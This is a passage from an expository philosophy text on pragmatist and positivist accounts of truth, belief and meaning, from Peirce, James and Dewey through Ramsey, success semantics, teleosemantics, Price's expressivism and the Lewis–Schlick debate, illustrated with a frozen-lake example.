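The later answer is more believable, but it commits Peirce to a fact about whether the stone would have resisted a scratch, in addition to the facts about what actually happened to it. Other diamonds give us good evidence about this further fact, but nobody can ever observe it directly. Mach, who regarded laws as summaries of cases, did not allow for such facts.

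Carnap had the same trouble in *Testability and Meaning*, with a match that burns up before anyone puts it in water. If "soluble" means "if it is put in water, it dissolves", then the match was soluble, because logicians usually treat a conditional as true whenever its first part is false. To avoid this result, Carnap specified what "soluble" means only for things that someone has put in water, and left the others undecided unless a further law covers them. Peirce had said something close to this in 1878 and later took it back.

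### Almost a positivist

Peirce called his view a kind of "prope-positivism", from the Latin for "near". Like the Vienna Circle after him, he expected to show that nearly all propositions about ultimate being are meaningless or absurd, and that philosophers can investigate the remaining problems by scientific methods.

He listed three differences from other views of this type, two of which concern philosophy and instinctive belief. He wanted to keep a purified philosophy, while the others only jeered at metaphysics, sometimes in "long-drawn-out parodies". He also accepted most of our instinctive beliefs, because he thought that inquirers have to start from the beliefs they actually have. They cannot start from a doubt they do not feel. Nor can they start from pure sensations, since what we perceive is already a product of interpretation, so he would have had little use for Schlick's "here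 now blue" as a starting point.

He also insisted on scholastic realism, the medieval doctrine that some general things, such as kinds and laws, are real and not just names. This is the deepest of the three differences, and it allowed him to say that the untested diamond was hard. A strict positivist would have counted this realism as the sort of metaphysics that the maxim was supposed to remove.

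### Three accounts of truth

Peirce, James and Dewey each also had an account of truth, and critics have often quoted a sentence from one to refute another.

For Peirce, the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real is what that opinion represents. His example was the speed of light. Measurements that use the moons of Jupiter and those that use apparatus on the ground differ at first but converge as the methods improve. Humanity might cling to a mistake for as long as it exists, but that would not change what enough investigation would have shown, so truth does not depend on what any particular person or group thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008), Peirce told a friend in 1908 that he did not claim inquirers would always converge on an opinion, only that he called nothing else truth.

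The same entry mentions the number of cakes on a tray at a party long ago, which nobody can now recover. Peirce replied to such cases that no one can tell what a billion years of science might uncover, and pointed out that people had recently learned what the stars are made of. This expresses a hope but gives little reason to think anyone could recover the number of cakes. After he accepted would-bes, he could have given a better reply, that the truth is what someone would have found by counting the cakes at the time. But then there was a definite number of cakes to count, and a realist will say that the cakes make the belief true and counting them only reveals that it is true.

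James, in *Pragmatism* (1907), accepted the dictionary definition of truth as agreement with reality and asked what difference this agreement makes in someone's life. A person lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow path, thinks of a house at the end of it, follows the path and is saved. The idea of the house agreed with reality by leading the person to it. James called true whatever "proves itself to be good in the way of belief", and wrote that truth "happens to an idea" as experience bears it out. Most of our beliefs are never tested this way. We take the thing on the wall for a clock without looking at the works, and James compared such beliefs to banknotes, which circulate on credit as long as somebody somewhere can pay in cash.

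James also counted benefits other than successful prediction toward a belief's truth. People who believe in the Absolute can take a "moral holiday" now and then, trusting that the world is in better hands than theirs. James said the belief is true to that extent. He still rejected it, because it clashed with other beliefs he was not prepared to give up.

Dewey, in *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), used "warranted assertibility" for what an inquiry achieves. For him, inquiry starts with an unsettled situation and ends by settling it. When a fire alarm sounds in a crowded hall, people find out what is fixed, such as where the fire and the exits are, use this to form a plan, and test it by acting on it. An assertion is warranted for as long as properly conducted inquiry supports it. In a footnote, Dewey called Peirce's definition of truth the best he knew, so he probably didn't intend warranted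 assertibility as a competing definition.

The lake example shows how the three accounts differ. Suppose a careful surveyor drills twenty holes on Saturday and declares the whole lake safe. A warm spring has thinned the ice beside the reeds, where nobody drilled and nobody skates. On Dewey's account, the surveyor's assertion was warranted on Saturday. James would say that the belief has worked so far and that we should be ready to call it false tomorrow. On Peirce's account, the belief was false from the start, because further drilling would have exposed the mistake. A correspondence theorist would also call it false from the start.

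### The spectator theory of knowledge

In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), Dewey attacked what he called the spectator theory of knowledge, which he found in most philosophers since the Greeks. They had modelled knowing on seeing. They thought the mind takes in a finished reality without changing it, just as light from an object changes the eye but not the object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey traced this theory to the fear and uncertainty of early human life, which made people value a priestly kind of knowledge that promised stability and stood above practical work.

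Dewey instead modeled knowing on laboratory work. To find out what a lump of metal is, a chemist heats it, puts it in acid and sees how it responds, rather than just looking at it. On this view, knowing is an action that changes the world. So a belief cannot be a copy that the mind receives passively, because the believer had to do something to get it.

The obvious reply is that someone who drills through the ice changes it but wants to know how thick it was before. Historians cannot change the past, and astronomers do not change the stars. Dewey answered that astronomers do change the conditions under which they observe the stars, for instance by passing starlight through a prism. He was right, but they act on the light that reaches the telescope, and their conclusions are about the star. His argument shows that knowers are not passive, but not that there was no fact about the star, or the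 ice, before anyone investigated. The stronger claim, that inquiry changes what it studies, seems more convincing when a doctor diagnoses and treats a patient than when a surveyor measures a lake.

### Can a useful belief be false?

In 1908 the Cambridge philosophers G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell both published attacks on James's account of truth. Their main objection was that a false belief can be useful. A traveller whose watch is slow may miss a train that later crashes, and so survive because of a mistake about the time. Moore added that some true beliefs are no use to anyone, and that a belief's usefulness can change over time. If truth were usefulness, a belief about Julius Caesar could be true one day and false the next, though nothing about Caesar had changed. Russell later joked that Santa Claus exists by James's standard, because the hypothesis of Santa Claus works very well.

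The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the joke unfair. James wrote that the true is what is expedient "in the long run and on the whole", and a child who relies on Santa Claus for long enough will be disappointed. But this reply does not help with the traveller, who never learns about the mistake or suffers from it.

Russell's best point was that James used "works" in two senses. A hypothesis works in science if its predictions are borne out. A religious belief may work by making people happier, which is an effect of *believing* it and may have nothing to do with whether what they believe is so. Dewey made a similar criticism of James in the same year. Dewey said he had never identified truth with any satisfaction except the kind that comes when an idea, used as a hypothesis, does what it was meant to do.

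In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), James called it a "slander" to say that, on his view, a belief that something exists could be true when the thing does not exist. He replied that "true" always refers to a particular believer. Suppose James believes that Shakespeare wrote the plays, and tells a pragmatist who thinks Bacon wrote them. The pragmatist can admit that the belief is true *for James* and still think that Shakespeare did not write the plays. This does not answer the objection, because Moore and Russell were asking about the second judgement, whether Shakespeare wrote the plays, and "true for James" seems to mean little more than that James believes he did and finds that the belief works well for him.

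The objection therefore applies to James but not to Peirce, since further inquiry would show that the traveller's watch was slow. Russell also raised it against Dewey. He said that a follower of Dewey who was asked whether he had coffee at breakfast would have to believe first that he did and then that he did not, and compare the consequences. Dewey replied that only consequences that resolve the problem under inquiry count, so his follower would look for evidence such as a dirty cup.

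### Truth and the test of truth

Schlick criticised James on different grounds. In *Das Wesen der Wahrheit nach der modernen Logik* ("The Nature of Truth in Modern Logic", 1910), he agreed that people find out whether a judgement is true by verifying it, but he thought that the pragmatists had confused the test of truth with truth itself. Similarly, we use a thermometer reading to find out whether a patient has a fever, but the reading is not the fever itself. For Schlick, a judgement is true if it is correlated unambiguously with a fact, whether or not anyone has checked.

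This counts heavily against the claim that truth "happens to" an idea. Before the lost walker followed the cow path, there either was a house at the end or there was not. James could reply that unverified beliefs are true if we *could* verify them, and he insisted that he took real objects for granted. But the walker could verify his belief only because the house was there, so its truth depended on the house, as Schlick maintained. By 1932 Schlick had tied the *meaning* of a statement to how we would verify it. This was consistent with his view of truth, because the world still determines the results of the tests that give a statement its meaning.

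Dewey escapes the criticism if warranted assertibility is only a name for what inquiry achieves. Peirce's position is harder to judge, because he explained truth by where testing would end, though he did not identify it with any test actually made. In 1877 he wrote that investigators come to agree because real things act on their senses. A year later he explained what "real" means by the agreement they would reach. If the reality of the ice explains why everyone who drills it would agree, it is hard to see how its reality could also consist in that agreement. Scholars still argue over whether Peirce could hold both views.

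## Belief defined by what it does: Ramsey, biological function and expressivism

Bain and Peirce defined belief by readiness to act, but people can be more or less ready. Someone may walk onto the ice to rescue a child but not to fetch a dropped glove, without changing their mind about the ice. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Frank Ramsey used such differences in readiness to measure belief.

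### Measuring belief by choices

Ramsey first considered measuring a belief by how strongly the believer feels it. He rejected this because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted, even though they are surest of it. He proposed measuring a belief by what people will risk on it instead.

In Ramsey's example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right, sets off along it, and then sees someone across the fields who could give directions. How far the traveller will go to ask depends on how bad it would be to take the wrong road and on how confident they are. A confident traveller will make only a short detour.

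The ice works in the same way. Suppose that crossing the lake saves 20 minutes compared with walking round it, and that falling in would be as bad for the walker as losing 1,980 minutes, or 33 hours. Let p be the walker's credence that the ice will hold, meaning their degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. If walking round counts as zero, crossing is worth 20p − 1,980(1 − p). Someone who just barely crosses finds the two options about equal:

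20p = 1,980(1 − p), so p = 1,980 / 2,000 = 0.99

Someone who dreads the water just as much, but sets out only when crossing saves 220 minutes, has a credence of 0.9.

The figure of 1,980 depends on what the walker wants, and we cannot infer that from a single choice. Bradley's *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes Ramsey's task as separating what belief and desire each contribute to a choice.

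Ramsey began with a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose someone who prefers tea to coffee is offered either tea on heads and coffee on tails, or the reverse. If they do not mind which offer they get, they must think heads and tails equally likely, and we can tell this without knowing how much they prefer tea. The coin can then be used to measure desires. An outcome lies halfway in value between two others if the person would as soon have it for certain as toss the coin for the other two. By repeating this, Ramsey could build a scale of values and use it to work out credences from other choices. The minutes in the ice example stand in for such a scale, since few people think that losing 33 hours is exactly 99 times as bad as losing 20 minutes.

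Ramsey also showed that people whose preferences are consistent have credences that obey the laws of probability. Suppose a skater breaks these laws by having a credence of 0.99 that the ice will hold and 0.05 that it won't. The skater should be willing to pay 99p for a ticket worth £1 if the ice holds, and 5p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost £1.04 and always pay £1, so the skater loses 4p whether or not the ice holds.

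Few people are as consistent as the method requires, and Ramsey later claimed less for it. In his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he stopped reading credence psychologically and treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. Two perfectly consistent people can also have credences of 0.99 and 0.2 that the same ice will hold, and nothing in their preferences shows which of them is closer to the truth. The method also assumes that we already know what they are betting on. It measures how strongly someone believes that the ice will hold, but does not explain what makes this a belief about ice.

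### The chicken and the caterpillar

Ramsey suggested an answer for simple cases in his half of a symposium, Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). If a chicken avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it, we might say the chicken believes such caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey thought the pragmatists could well be right about this kind of belief. On their view, the belief has this content because the chicken's behaviour is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. If they are harmless, the belief is false and the chicken is missing a meal.

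This avoids the difficulty James ran into. Usefulness helps to determine what the chicken believes, but whether the belief is true depends on the caterpillars. Ramsey thought there was no separate problem of truth, because "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than "Caesar was murdered". Once we have explained what makes a state the belief that Caesar was murdered, we know it is true if he was murdered and false if he was not.

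Ramsey did not extend the chicken's case to beliefs that people put into words. He thought such a belief consisted of words and a feeling of belief, and that its importance lay in its causes and effects. He wrote that the essence of pragmatism was to define a sentence's meaning by the actions that asserting it would lead to. He felt certain of this, "but of nothing more definite".

### Success semantics

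In 1990 the philosopher Jamie Whyte proposed a more ambitious theory, called success semantics, which covers all beliefs. Its central principle, quoted in Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012), is that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when the belief combines with any desire to cause an action, the action fulfils that desire. The belief that the ice will hold leads someone who wants to reach the far shore to walk across, and someone who wants to catch perch to set up a stool in the middle of the lake. Both actions will succeed only if the ice is strong enough.

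An action's success depends on more than one belief. A walker who is right about the ice still fails to meet a friend who is waiting on a different shore. The standard reply is to compare several actions. The belief about the ice combines with a belief about the friend in one action and with a belief about perch in another, so its content is what it contributes to the success of both. Similarly, someone can work out the price of bread from several shopping bills, even if none lists it separately.

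Obstacles that the person has never thought about are harder to deal with. Simon Blackburn and Robert Brandom pointed out that an action can fail even when every belief behind it is true. In Nanay's example, someone correctly believes that the cookies are in the kitchen cupboard, but the cupboard is locked. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way, and that this belief was false. Nanay objects that people can act without any such belief. They only have to lack the belief that there *is* an obstacle, and they often try things that they think might fail. Whyte could define the extra belief as whatever would make success certain if it were true, but then his principle would be true by definition and uninformative.

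González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, thinks this last step is too quick, because we could still learn something by comparing actions. His own objection is that the comparison never ends. Suppose a cook believes the water in a pot is boiling. The cook may fail to make a meal because the pasta is rotten, so we also consider using the water to set a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta wouldn't affect that, but a lot of salt in the water would. Very low air pressure or someone knocking over the pot would spoil both actions. We can always look for a further action that avoids a shared obstacle, but a real believer is disposed to do only a limited number of things. The theory therefore has trouble explaining why the belief is just that the water is boiling, and not also that the pressure is normal and nobody is about to knock over the pot.

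Nanay would keep the theory only for the simple states that directly guide action, and requires only that a correct state make success more likely. But as González de Prado Salas points out, animals and young children have the fewest actions to compare, so the problem is worst in the cases where the theory looked most promising. Perhaps the chicken's belief is no more specific than "not good to eat", but that would be a modest result for a theory meant to explain belief in general.

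Success can also come from luck. In an example from González de Prado Salas, a traveller wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because their watch is an hour fast. Whyte replies that only a true belief would succeed in *all* the actions it might lead to, and this traveller's belief would fail if their watch were accurate. Blackburn instead ties content to what explains success when success is not an accident. González de Prado Salas doubts that this gives one answer for everyone. When a bird catches an insect, someone who studies flight may explain the catch by the state of the air, while someone else mentions only the insect's path. If content depends on explanation, and explanation depends on the explainer's interests, then content again depends on an observer.

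Whyte defined the content of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires, so he needed a separate account of what desires are for. *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler, 2006) sets out Whyte's 1991 account. On this account, someone's desire is for chocolate if getting chocolate from the fridge ends the desire and makes them more likely to go to the fridge the next time they have it. Whyte included the second condition because a glass of sour milk can end hunger without making anyone more likely to drink it again. He recognised that a convincing imitation can meet both conditions, as when someone who wants real cherries is satisfied by fake ones. He therefore asked what would still satisfy the person if their senses were better. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we must already know what the person wants to know which changes would count as improvements.

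The account cannot cover the desire to be cremated, since the person is dead and cannot repeat the action. Whyte hoped to start with basic desires, such as the one for chocolate, use them to find the content of beliefs, and then work from those beliefs to the content of the remaining desires. Chandler pointed out that Whyte's principle defines a belief by its success in combination with *any* desire, so we would need to know the content of all the relevant desires before we could use it. Ramsey's measurement avoided this problem because he worked out belief and desire together from a whole pattern of preferences, but he took for granted what the options were.

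### Content and natural selection

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau looked to biology for a more definite starting point. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is how earlier hearts helped their owners survive, and a heart has this function even when it stops. From the mid-1980s, they applied the same idea to states of mind, in works that *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* calls groundbreaking. Their view is a form of teleosemantics, a group of theories that make a state's content depend at least partly on biological or similar functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

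Papineau's *Teleosemantics* uses monkeys' alarm calls as an example. One call makes monkeys run into the trees, another makes them look up for eagles, and a third makes them look down for snakes. Following Millikan, Papineau distinguishes the monkey that produces a call from those that respond to it, and holds that the responses determine the call's content. The first call means that there is a leopard because running into the trees helps monkeys survive when there is a leopard.

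This deals with several of Whyte's problems. Success no longer has to follow every time. A monkey may hear a leopard call, climb onto a rotten branch and fall, but the call was still about a leopard, because leopards explain why natural selection favoured the response. Luck today does not change a state's function either. Desires can similarly get their content from the results that natural selection favoured them for producing.

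However, natural selection may not determine a single content. A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past, which are usually flies. The state that makes it snap could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". In the ponds where frogs evolved, these nearly always went together. Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that selection therefore cannot determine which one the state means. The choice matters because a frog that snaps at an air-gun pellet has made a mistake if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

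Millikan looks at what the rest of the frog needs. Its stomach needs food, so the state is about food. Karen Neander looks at what the frog's visual system can respond to, which favours "small, dark, moving thing". Other philosophers accept that the content is indeterminate and doubt that this is a serious problem. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the objection as one of the main reasons some philosophers think biological accounts of content might fail altogether. That seems too pessimistic if we consider only frogs, because an animal that does just one thing with a state may not have a thought as precise as any of our words. But people can tell flies from pellets and food from poison, and nobody has yet shown in detail how a history of selection gives their beliefs such precise contents, especially when the beliefs are about things none of their ancestors met.

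The biological account also differs from Ramsey's on what counts as a believer. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating by chance an exact physical copy of a person. The copy would walk across the ice, or refuse to, in the same circumstances as the original. It therefore has the same credences by Ramsey's measurement, but on Millikan's account it has no beliefs when it first appears, because its states have no history and so no functions. Philosophers still dispute whether this result is absurd or only surprising.

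### Price and the two kinds of representation

All the theories so far try to say what a state is about, whereas expressivists start by asking what state of mind a sentence expresses and what people use it for. The logical positivists had treated moral statements in roughly this way, and in "General Propositions and Causality" (1929) Ramsey did the same for laws of nature. In 1927 he had thought that "all men are mortal" was a long conjunction about every man there is, but two years later he called it a rule for judging that anyone we meet is mortal. Someone who rejects such a law declines to follow the rule. Treating laws as rules removes the positivists' difficulty about verifying a law in infinitely many cases, because a rule doesn't need verifying.

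The Australian philosopher Huw Price wants to extend this approach to every kind of statement. In *Expressivism, Pragmatism and Representationalism* (2013), he distinguishes two senses that philosophers give to "representation". A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank because its job is to vary with that level. Price calls this e-representation (the "e" suggests the environment). A statement can also count as a representation because of its place in reasoning, including what supports it and what follows from it. He calls this i-representation (the "i" suggests inference).

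The belief that the ice will hold does both, since it responds to the state of the lake and supports conclusions about dogs and vans. But the claim that it is wrong to let children out on thin ice has a place in reasoning even if there is no property of wrongness for it to track. Price thinks philosophers who expect every meaningful statement to match something in the world have assumed that the second kind of representation requires the first.

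He concludes that no area of discourse needs description as its starting point, and that for every vocabulary we should first ask why creatures like us use it. He continues an attack, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Richard Rorty, on the idea that language mirrors the world. Unlike Rorty, he keeps a place for states that track their surroundings.

Blackburn, who is an expressivist about ethics, does not think the approach can work everywhere. To explain why people talk about ice, we have to mention ice, because they see it, slip on it and fall through it. To explain why they talk about right and wrong, we may only need to mention their need to get along. Price can reply that the first explanation just shows that talk about ice involves e-representation. The reply is fair, but it leaves a clear difference between the two cases, and a realist may say they meant this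 difference when they called talk about ice descriptive.

### The Frege–Geach problem

In 1965 the British philosopher Peter Geach raised a difficulty for expressivists that he traced to Gottlob Frege. The following argument illustrates it. It is wrong to let children out on thin ice. If it is wrong to let children out on thin ice, then it is wrong to pay their brother to take them out. So it is wrong to pay their brother to take them out.

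The argument is valid. A simple expressivist holds that the first sentence expresses disapproval of letting children out. But someone can accept the "if" sentence without disapproving of anything. So either "wrong" changes its meaning between the first sentence and the second, in which case the argument equivocates, or its meaning was never just disapproval.

A pragmatist about ordinary belief has the same problem. Someone can say "If the ice will hold, the van can cross" without being ready to step onto the lake, yet "the ice will hold" has to mean the same in that sentence as when the surveyor asserts it.

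In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn proposed that the "if" sentence expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of letting the children out while not disapproving of paying their brother. Someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion therefore disapproves of their own combination of attitudes. Critics replied that this is a moral failing, like hypocrisy, whereas accepting the premises of a valid argument and rejecting its conclusion is a mistake in logic.

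A more promising reply uses an idea from Ramsey in 1927. He explained "either *p* or *q*" by the possibilities that a believer rejects. Someone who believes that either the ice will hold or the bridge is open rejects one of four combinations, weak ice and a closed bridge, and will act roughly as if it could be ignored. Ramsey admitted that he could not explain the part about action accurately. An inference is valid if its premises rule out every possibility that its conclusion rules out. Allan Gibbard later extended this to moral sentences by combining each way the world might be with a set of norms that someone might accept. On this view, "if" has the same function in moral and factual sentences.

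Expressivists still have to explain the word "not". Someone might not think that skating is wrong, might think that skating is *not wrong*, or might think that *not skating* is wrong. An expressivist can say that the first person lacks disapproval of skating and the third disapproves of not skating. The second requires another attitude, such as tolerance, and the expressivist must then explain why tolerating and disapproving of the same thing is a contradiction. Ramsey and Moore's symposium already contains a version of this problem. Ramsey held that disbelieving *p* and believing not-*p* are equivalent because they share many causes and effects. He called defining this equivalence "the central difficulty of the subject" and thought that every theory faced it.

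Price can draw on Brandom, who explains content in terms of inference from the start. A person who asserts something takes responsibility for it in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons, and a person who says "if" states an inference they endorse. "The ice will hold" means the same asserted on its own as it does after "if" because it has the same links to other statements. This is probably the best reply for an expressivist about everything. But the links cannot all be between statements. Someone who could reason perfectly from "the ice will hold" to "the van can cross" would still not understand these words if they saw no connection between the words and anything they might drill or step on.

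### When people say one thing and do another

If a belief's role includes both what people say and what they do, it is not obvious what someone believes when the two conflict. Suppose a surveyor has drilled the ice, sincerely says it is safe, signs the notice and lets her own children skate, but cannot make herself step off the jetty. Her neighbour says just as sincerely that the ice is safe, but he keeps his children at home, drives the long way round and turns down every bet he is offered on the ice.

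The surveyor seems to believe the ice will hold and to be afraid of it anyway. Tamar Gendler described a similar case in 2008, in which tourists tremble on a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon, although they would never have stepped onto it if they thought it might break. She called the state behind the trembling an "alief", an automatic association that can persist when the person believes otherwise. The neighbour is different because all of his considered choices go against what he says, so he can be sincere and still be wrong about what he believes. Ramsey's method leads to the same conclusions, because it counts the children and the bets as evidence and does not treat one step off the jetty as decisive.

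People can make such mistakes about their own beliefs because, as Gareth Evans pointed out, when someone asks us whether we believe something, we usually consider the thing itself rather than our own minds. The neighbour considers the frost and the drill holes and correctly judges that the ice is safe. His answer is good evidence about the ice and about what he concludes when he thinks it over, but weaker evidence of how he will behave on a winter morning.

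It is sometimes unclear whether a person believes something. Eric Schwitzgebel's "Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs" (2010) describes Juliet, a white philosopher who sincerely and ably argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students consistently seem less bright to her, and she is surprised when one of them makes a clever remark. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right either to say that she believes in equal intelligence or to deny it. We should expect such cases if belief is a pattern of dispositions, because a person can have only part of the pattern. If beliefs are instead sentences stored in the head, the sentence is either there or not, and we have to explain why it affects Juliet's arguments so much more than her expectations. Her case seems to favour the functional account, but it counts against making either action or avowal the sole test of belief.

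### Does a functional account do away with description?

Ramsey explained the chicken's belief by saying that its behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, so his explanation is partly about the chicken and partly about the caterpillars. Whyte's account and the biological one are also about both the believer and the world. All three start from what a state does and then try to explain how it can be right or wrong about something independent of it. If one of them worked, it would show what correspondence consists in, and a realist would have no reason to object.

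Price would object to treating correspondence as the goal. But he can still say that the ice would have held even if nobody had been there, and that the belief that it would hold was true. He denies that the word "true" explains how the belief got its content. He disagrees with the realist about the order of explanation, but he can accept the same everyday claims about the lake.

Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a problem for theories that define content by success. We often explain someone's success by saying their beliefs were true. If having a belief with a certain content just means being in a state that leads to success under certain conditions, this explanation may be as empty as saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that such explanations can still be good even if content and success are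 linked by definition.

The reply seems right about the lake. One person gets across because they correctly believed the ice would hold, and another because they mistook the snow-covered lake for a field. Both were ready to walk and both arrived, but the first would have turned back on learning that the ice was thin, while the second would not have seen why it mattered. To explain this difference, we have to say what each took the world to be like.

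## What gives a belief its content: possible observation or bearing on action?

A positivist describes what someone believes by listing the observations that would show the belief to be true, while a pragmatist lists what the belief would lead the person to do. In the 1930s the Harvard pragmatist C. I. Lewis and members of the Vienna Circle argued about how much these lists differ. They began on friendly terms. Feigl, who met Lewis in 1930, wrote to Schlick that Lewis's pragmatism was "barely distinguishable from our positivism", as Misak reports in *Lewis and the Exiled Empiricists* (2025).

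Lewis was less sure. He agreed with the Circle that a meaningful statement must connect with experience, but he asked whose experience that had to be, and when. He raised these questions in his December 1933 presidential address to the eastern division of the American Philosophical Association, published the next year as *Experience and Meaning*.

### The wall behind one's back

Carnap had tried to build all knowledge out of one person's experience. Lewis thought this was true to how people know things, but he saw a problem with it. A person learns what others have seen only through their reports, and has access to the past only through present memory and to the future only through present imagination. If a statement has meaning only when someone can verify it decisively, and people can verify things only in their own experience at that moment, then nobody can mean anything beyond their present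 experience. Knowledge would then be only a "useless echo" of present data.

Lewis used this view to show what a theory of meaning has to avoid, without attributing it to anyone. He added that nobody can be mistaken about what is immediately before them, so if people knew only that, they could never be wrong, and calling them right would mean nothing. Schlick's "here now blue" has this drawback.

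Lewis's example was the wall behind his back. While he thought about it, he had memories, images and expectations. If he turned round, he would have perceptions, which are a different kind of experience. Lewis concluded that what he meant was something other than anything then in his mind, since otherwise he was either thinking only about an imagined wall or unable to know the real one. On his account, knowing involves two different experiences, holding a belief and verifying it. The belief is true if the experience the person anticipates is really available.

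Lewis connected this with action. An idea can guide what someone does only if it is about something they have not yet experienced. The person on the shore of the frozen lake already sees the ice, but they need a belief about what will happen when they step on it.

### A watch, the moon and an electron

The moment of verification may never come, so Lewis had to explain in what sense a belief must be verifiable. He worked through cases in which the verifying experience is harder and harder to reach.

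He saw his watch on the table. If it was really there, he could decide to pick it up and would then see details too small to make out from his chair.

In 1933 nobody could look at the far side of the moon. People believed it existed because the moon behaves like a solid body, and solid bodies have other sides. Their belief didn't specify whether the far side had mountains, although it either had them or didn't. Lewis concluded that a real thing is always more specific than anyone's idea of it, and that what we mean by the far side is what we would find if we flew there. The Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed it in 1959, and the pictures showed far fewer dark plains than on the side we see. Lewis's audience could not have anticipated this, but it was a fact about the same far side they had been talking about.

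Physicists infer electrons from the movement of oil droplets between charged plates and from tracks on photographs. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman held that the concept of an electron covers only such phenomena and the equations that connect them. Most people, and probably most physicists, think they believe in something more, though no microscope could show it. Lewis left the physics to physicists, but he would not call this further belief meaningless just because nobody knew how to check it. In his view, people who picture the electron as a tiny bullet mean something by it if they could recognise some experience as confirming that picture, however unlikely they are to have that experience; otherwise they are talking nonsense. He thought a stricter rule would "erect our ignorance as a limitation of reality".

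"Verifiable" has two senses. A statement may be verifiable because we could recognise the experience that would confirm it, or because we could actually reach that experience from where we are. Meaning requires only the first, though knowledge may require the second, since people who know something need some assurance that it is true.

### Stars without minds, and other people's toothache

Lewis then used this distinction against the Vienna Circle. He considered the hypothesis that the stars would keep to their courses if all minds disappeared from the universe. Nobody could check this, but we can imagine what an observer would see, and Lewis thought that was enough to give the hypothesis meaning. Even a positivist need not find this case hard. Carnap held that confirmation is gradual and never complete, and the laws of stellar motion do not mention minds, so evidence for those laws already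 supports the hypothesis.

Another person's toothache is a harder case, because a robot could have a swollen jaw and behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling anything. Schlick held that we can mean nothing by another person's experience beyond what would show in their reactions. Lewis replied that this assumes what is in dispute. He could not feel someone else's toothache, but he also could not yet feel a toothache he would have tomorrow, and he understood what it would be to have one. He concluded that he could mean both pains because he could imagine both.

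The comparison is imperfect, because Lewis could feel his own toothache tomorrow but could never feel the other person's. But if the moon has a far side whether or not anyone can get there, a positivist needs a further reason to treat the other person's pain differently.

The positivist's list and the pragmatist's also differ in this case. Peirce thought that a proposition's predicted experimental results are its entire bearing on conduct. If the robot is good enough, no observation distinguishes it from a person in pain, yet anyone who cares about suffering has a reason to help the person that doesn't apply to the robot. So a belief can matter to what we should do even when no observation by others would support it. Curiously, a pragmatist found the example and used it to argue for something closer to realism.

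### Schlick finds no serious divergence

Schlick's answer, *Meaning and Verification*, appeared in July 1936, a few weeks after his death. He agreed with Lewis that "verifiable" cannot mean "verifiable here and now", but he went further, arguing that only the logical possibility of verification matters to meaning. In his terms, something is *empirically* possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature, and *logically* possible if we can describe it without breaking the rules of our language.

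His examples of sentences that fail this test include "The campanile is 100 feet and 150 feet high" and "My friend died the day after tomorrow". Statements about the far side of the moon, an example he had already used in 1932, pass even if the laws of nature rule out travelling there.

Schlick had a good reason not to make meaning depend on what is empirically possible. If it did, we would have to try one method of verification after another to discover whether a sentence meant anything, and we would never know when to give up. He thought people who imagine this treat meaning as something hidden inside the sentence, like a nut in its shell. But we need to know what a sentence means before we can look for a way to check it.

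Schlick even accepted life after death as a meaningful hypothesis. Lewis had used it as an example of something that science could hardly verify. Schlick said that he could easily imagine watching his own funeral, and that the method of verification was "Wait until you die!" He concluded that there was "no serious divergence" between Lewis's pragmatism and the Viennese view.

The agreement made the principle less useful. Schlick had once dismissed the claim that every electron contains a nucleus with no outward effects, though the sentence breaks no ordinary rule of grammar. He could answer that the rules of a language must ultimately be explained by pointing to something, and that nobody has explained how to apply the word "nucleus" in this case. But then we have to judge, one word at a time, whether someone has given it a use, and the principle gives us little help with that.

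### Relevance to an active intent

Lewis did not accept that the disagreement was over. In December 1934, while Schlick was preparing his reply, Lewis wrote to him that he objected to the Circle treating the question of whether other minds exist as meaningless. He said he had never accused them of believing that only one mind exists. Ferrari (2019), in *Lewis and Schlick*, quotes this letter and a 1941 paper in which Lewis named a second difference. Lewis wrote that pragmatists emphasise "relevance to some active intent", which logical positivists largely or wholly leave out.

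According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, Lewis thought that someone who sees a table receives certain sensations and applies a concept to them. Applying the concept means expecting further sensations *if they act*, such as hardness if they reach out. A creature that could only watch would have no such expectations, so for Lewis only an active being can have knowledge.

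If this is a claim about what gives a belief its content, Lewis's example of the moon counts against it. In 1933 no one could do anything whose outcome depended on mountains on the moon's far side. Lewis could say that the belief concerns what someone *would* find if they went there and walked about, but that is almost exactly Schlick's answer. Whether we describe the visitor as acting or observing seems to make little difference to what the belief is about.

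His point is more convincing as an explanation of why people have the concepts they do. Lewis thought we bring concepts to experience and keep them as long as they serve our needs. People distinguish ice that will hold them from ice that will not because they want to cross lakes, but whether the ice will hold does not depend on what they want.

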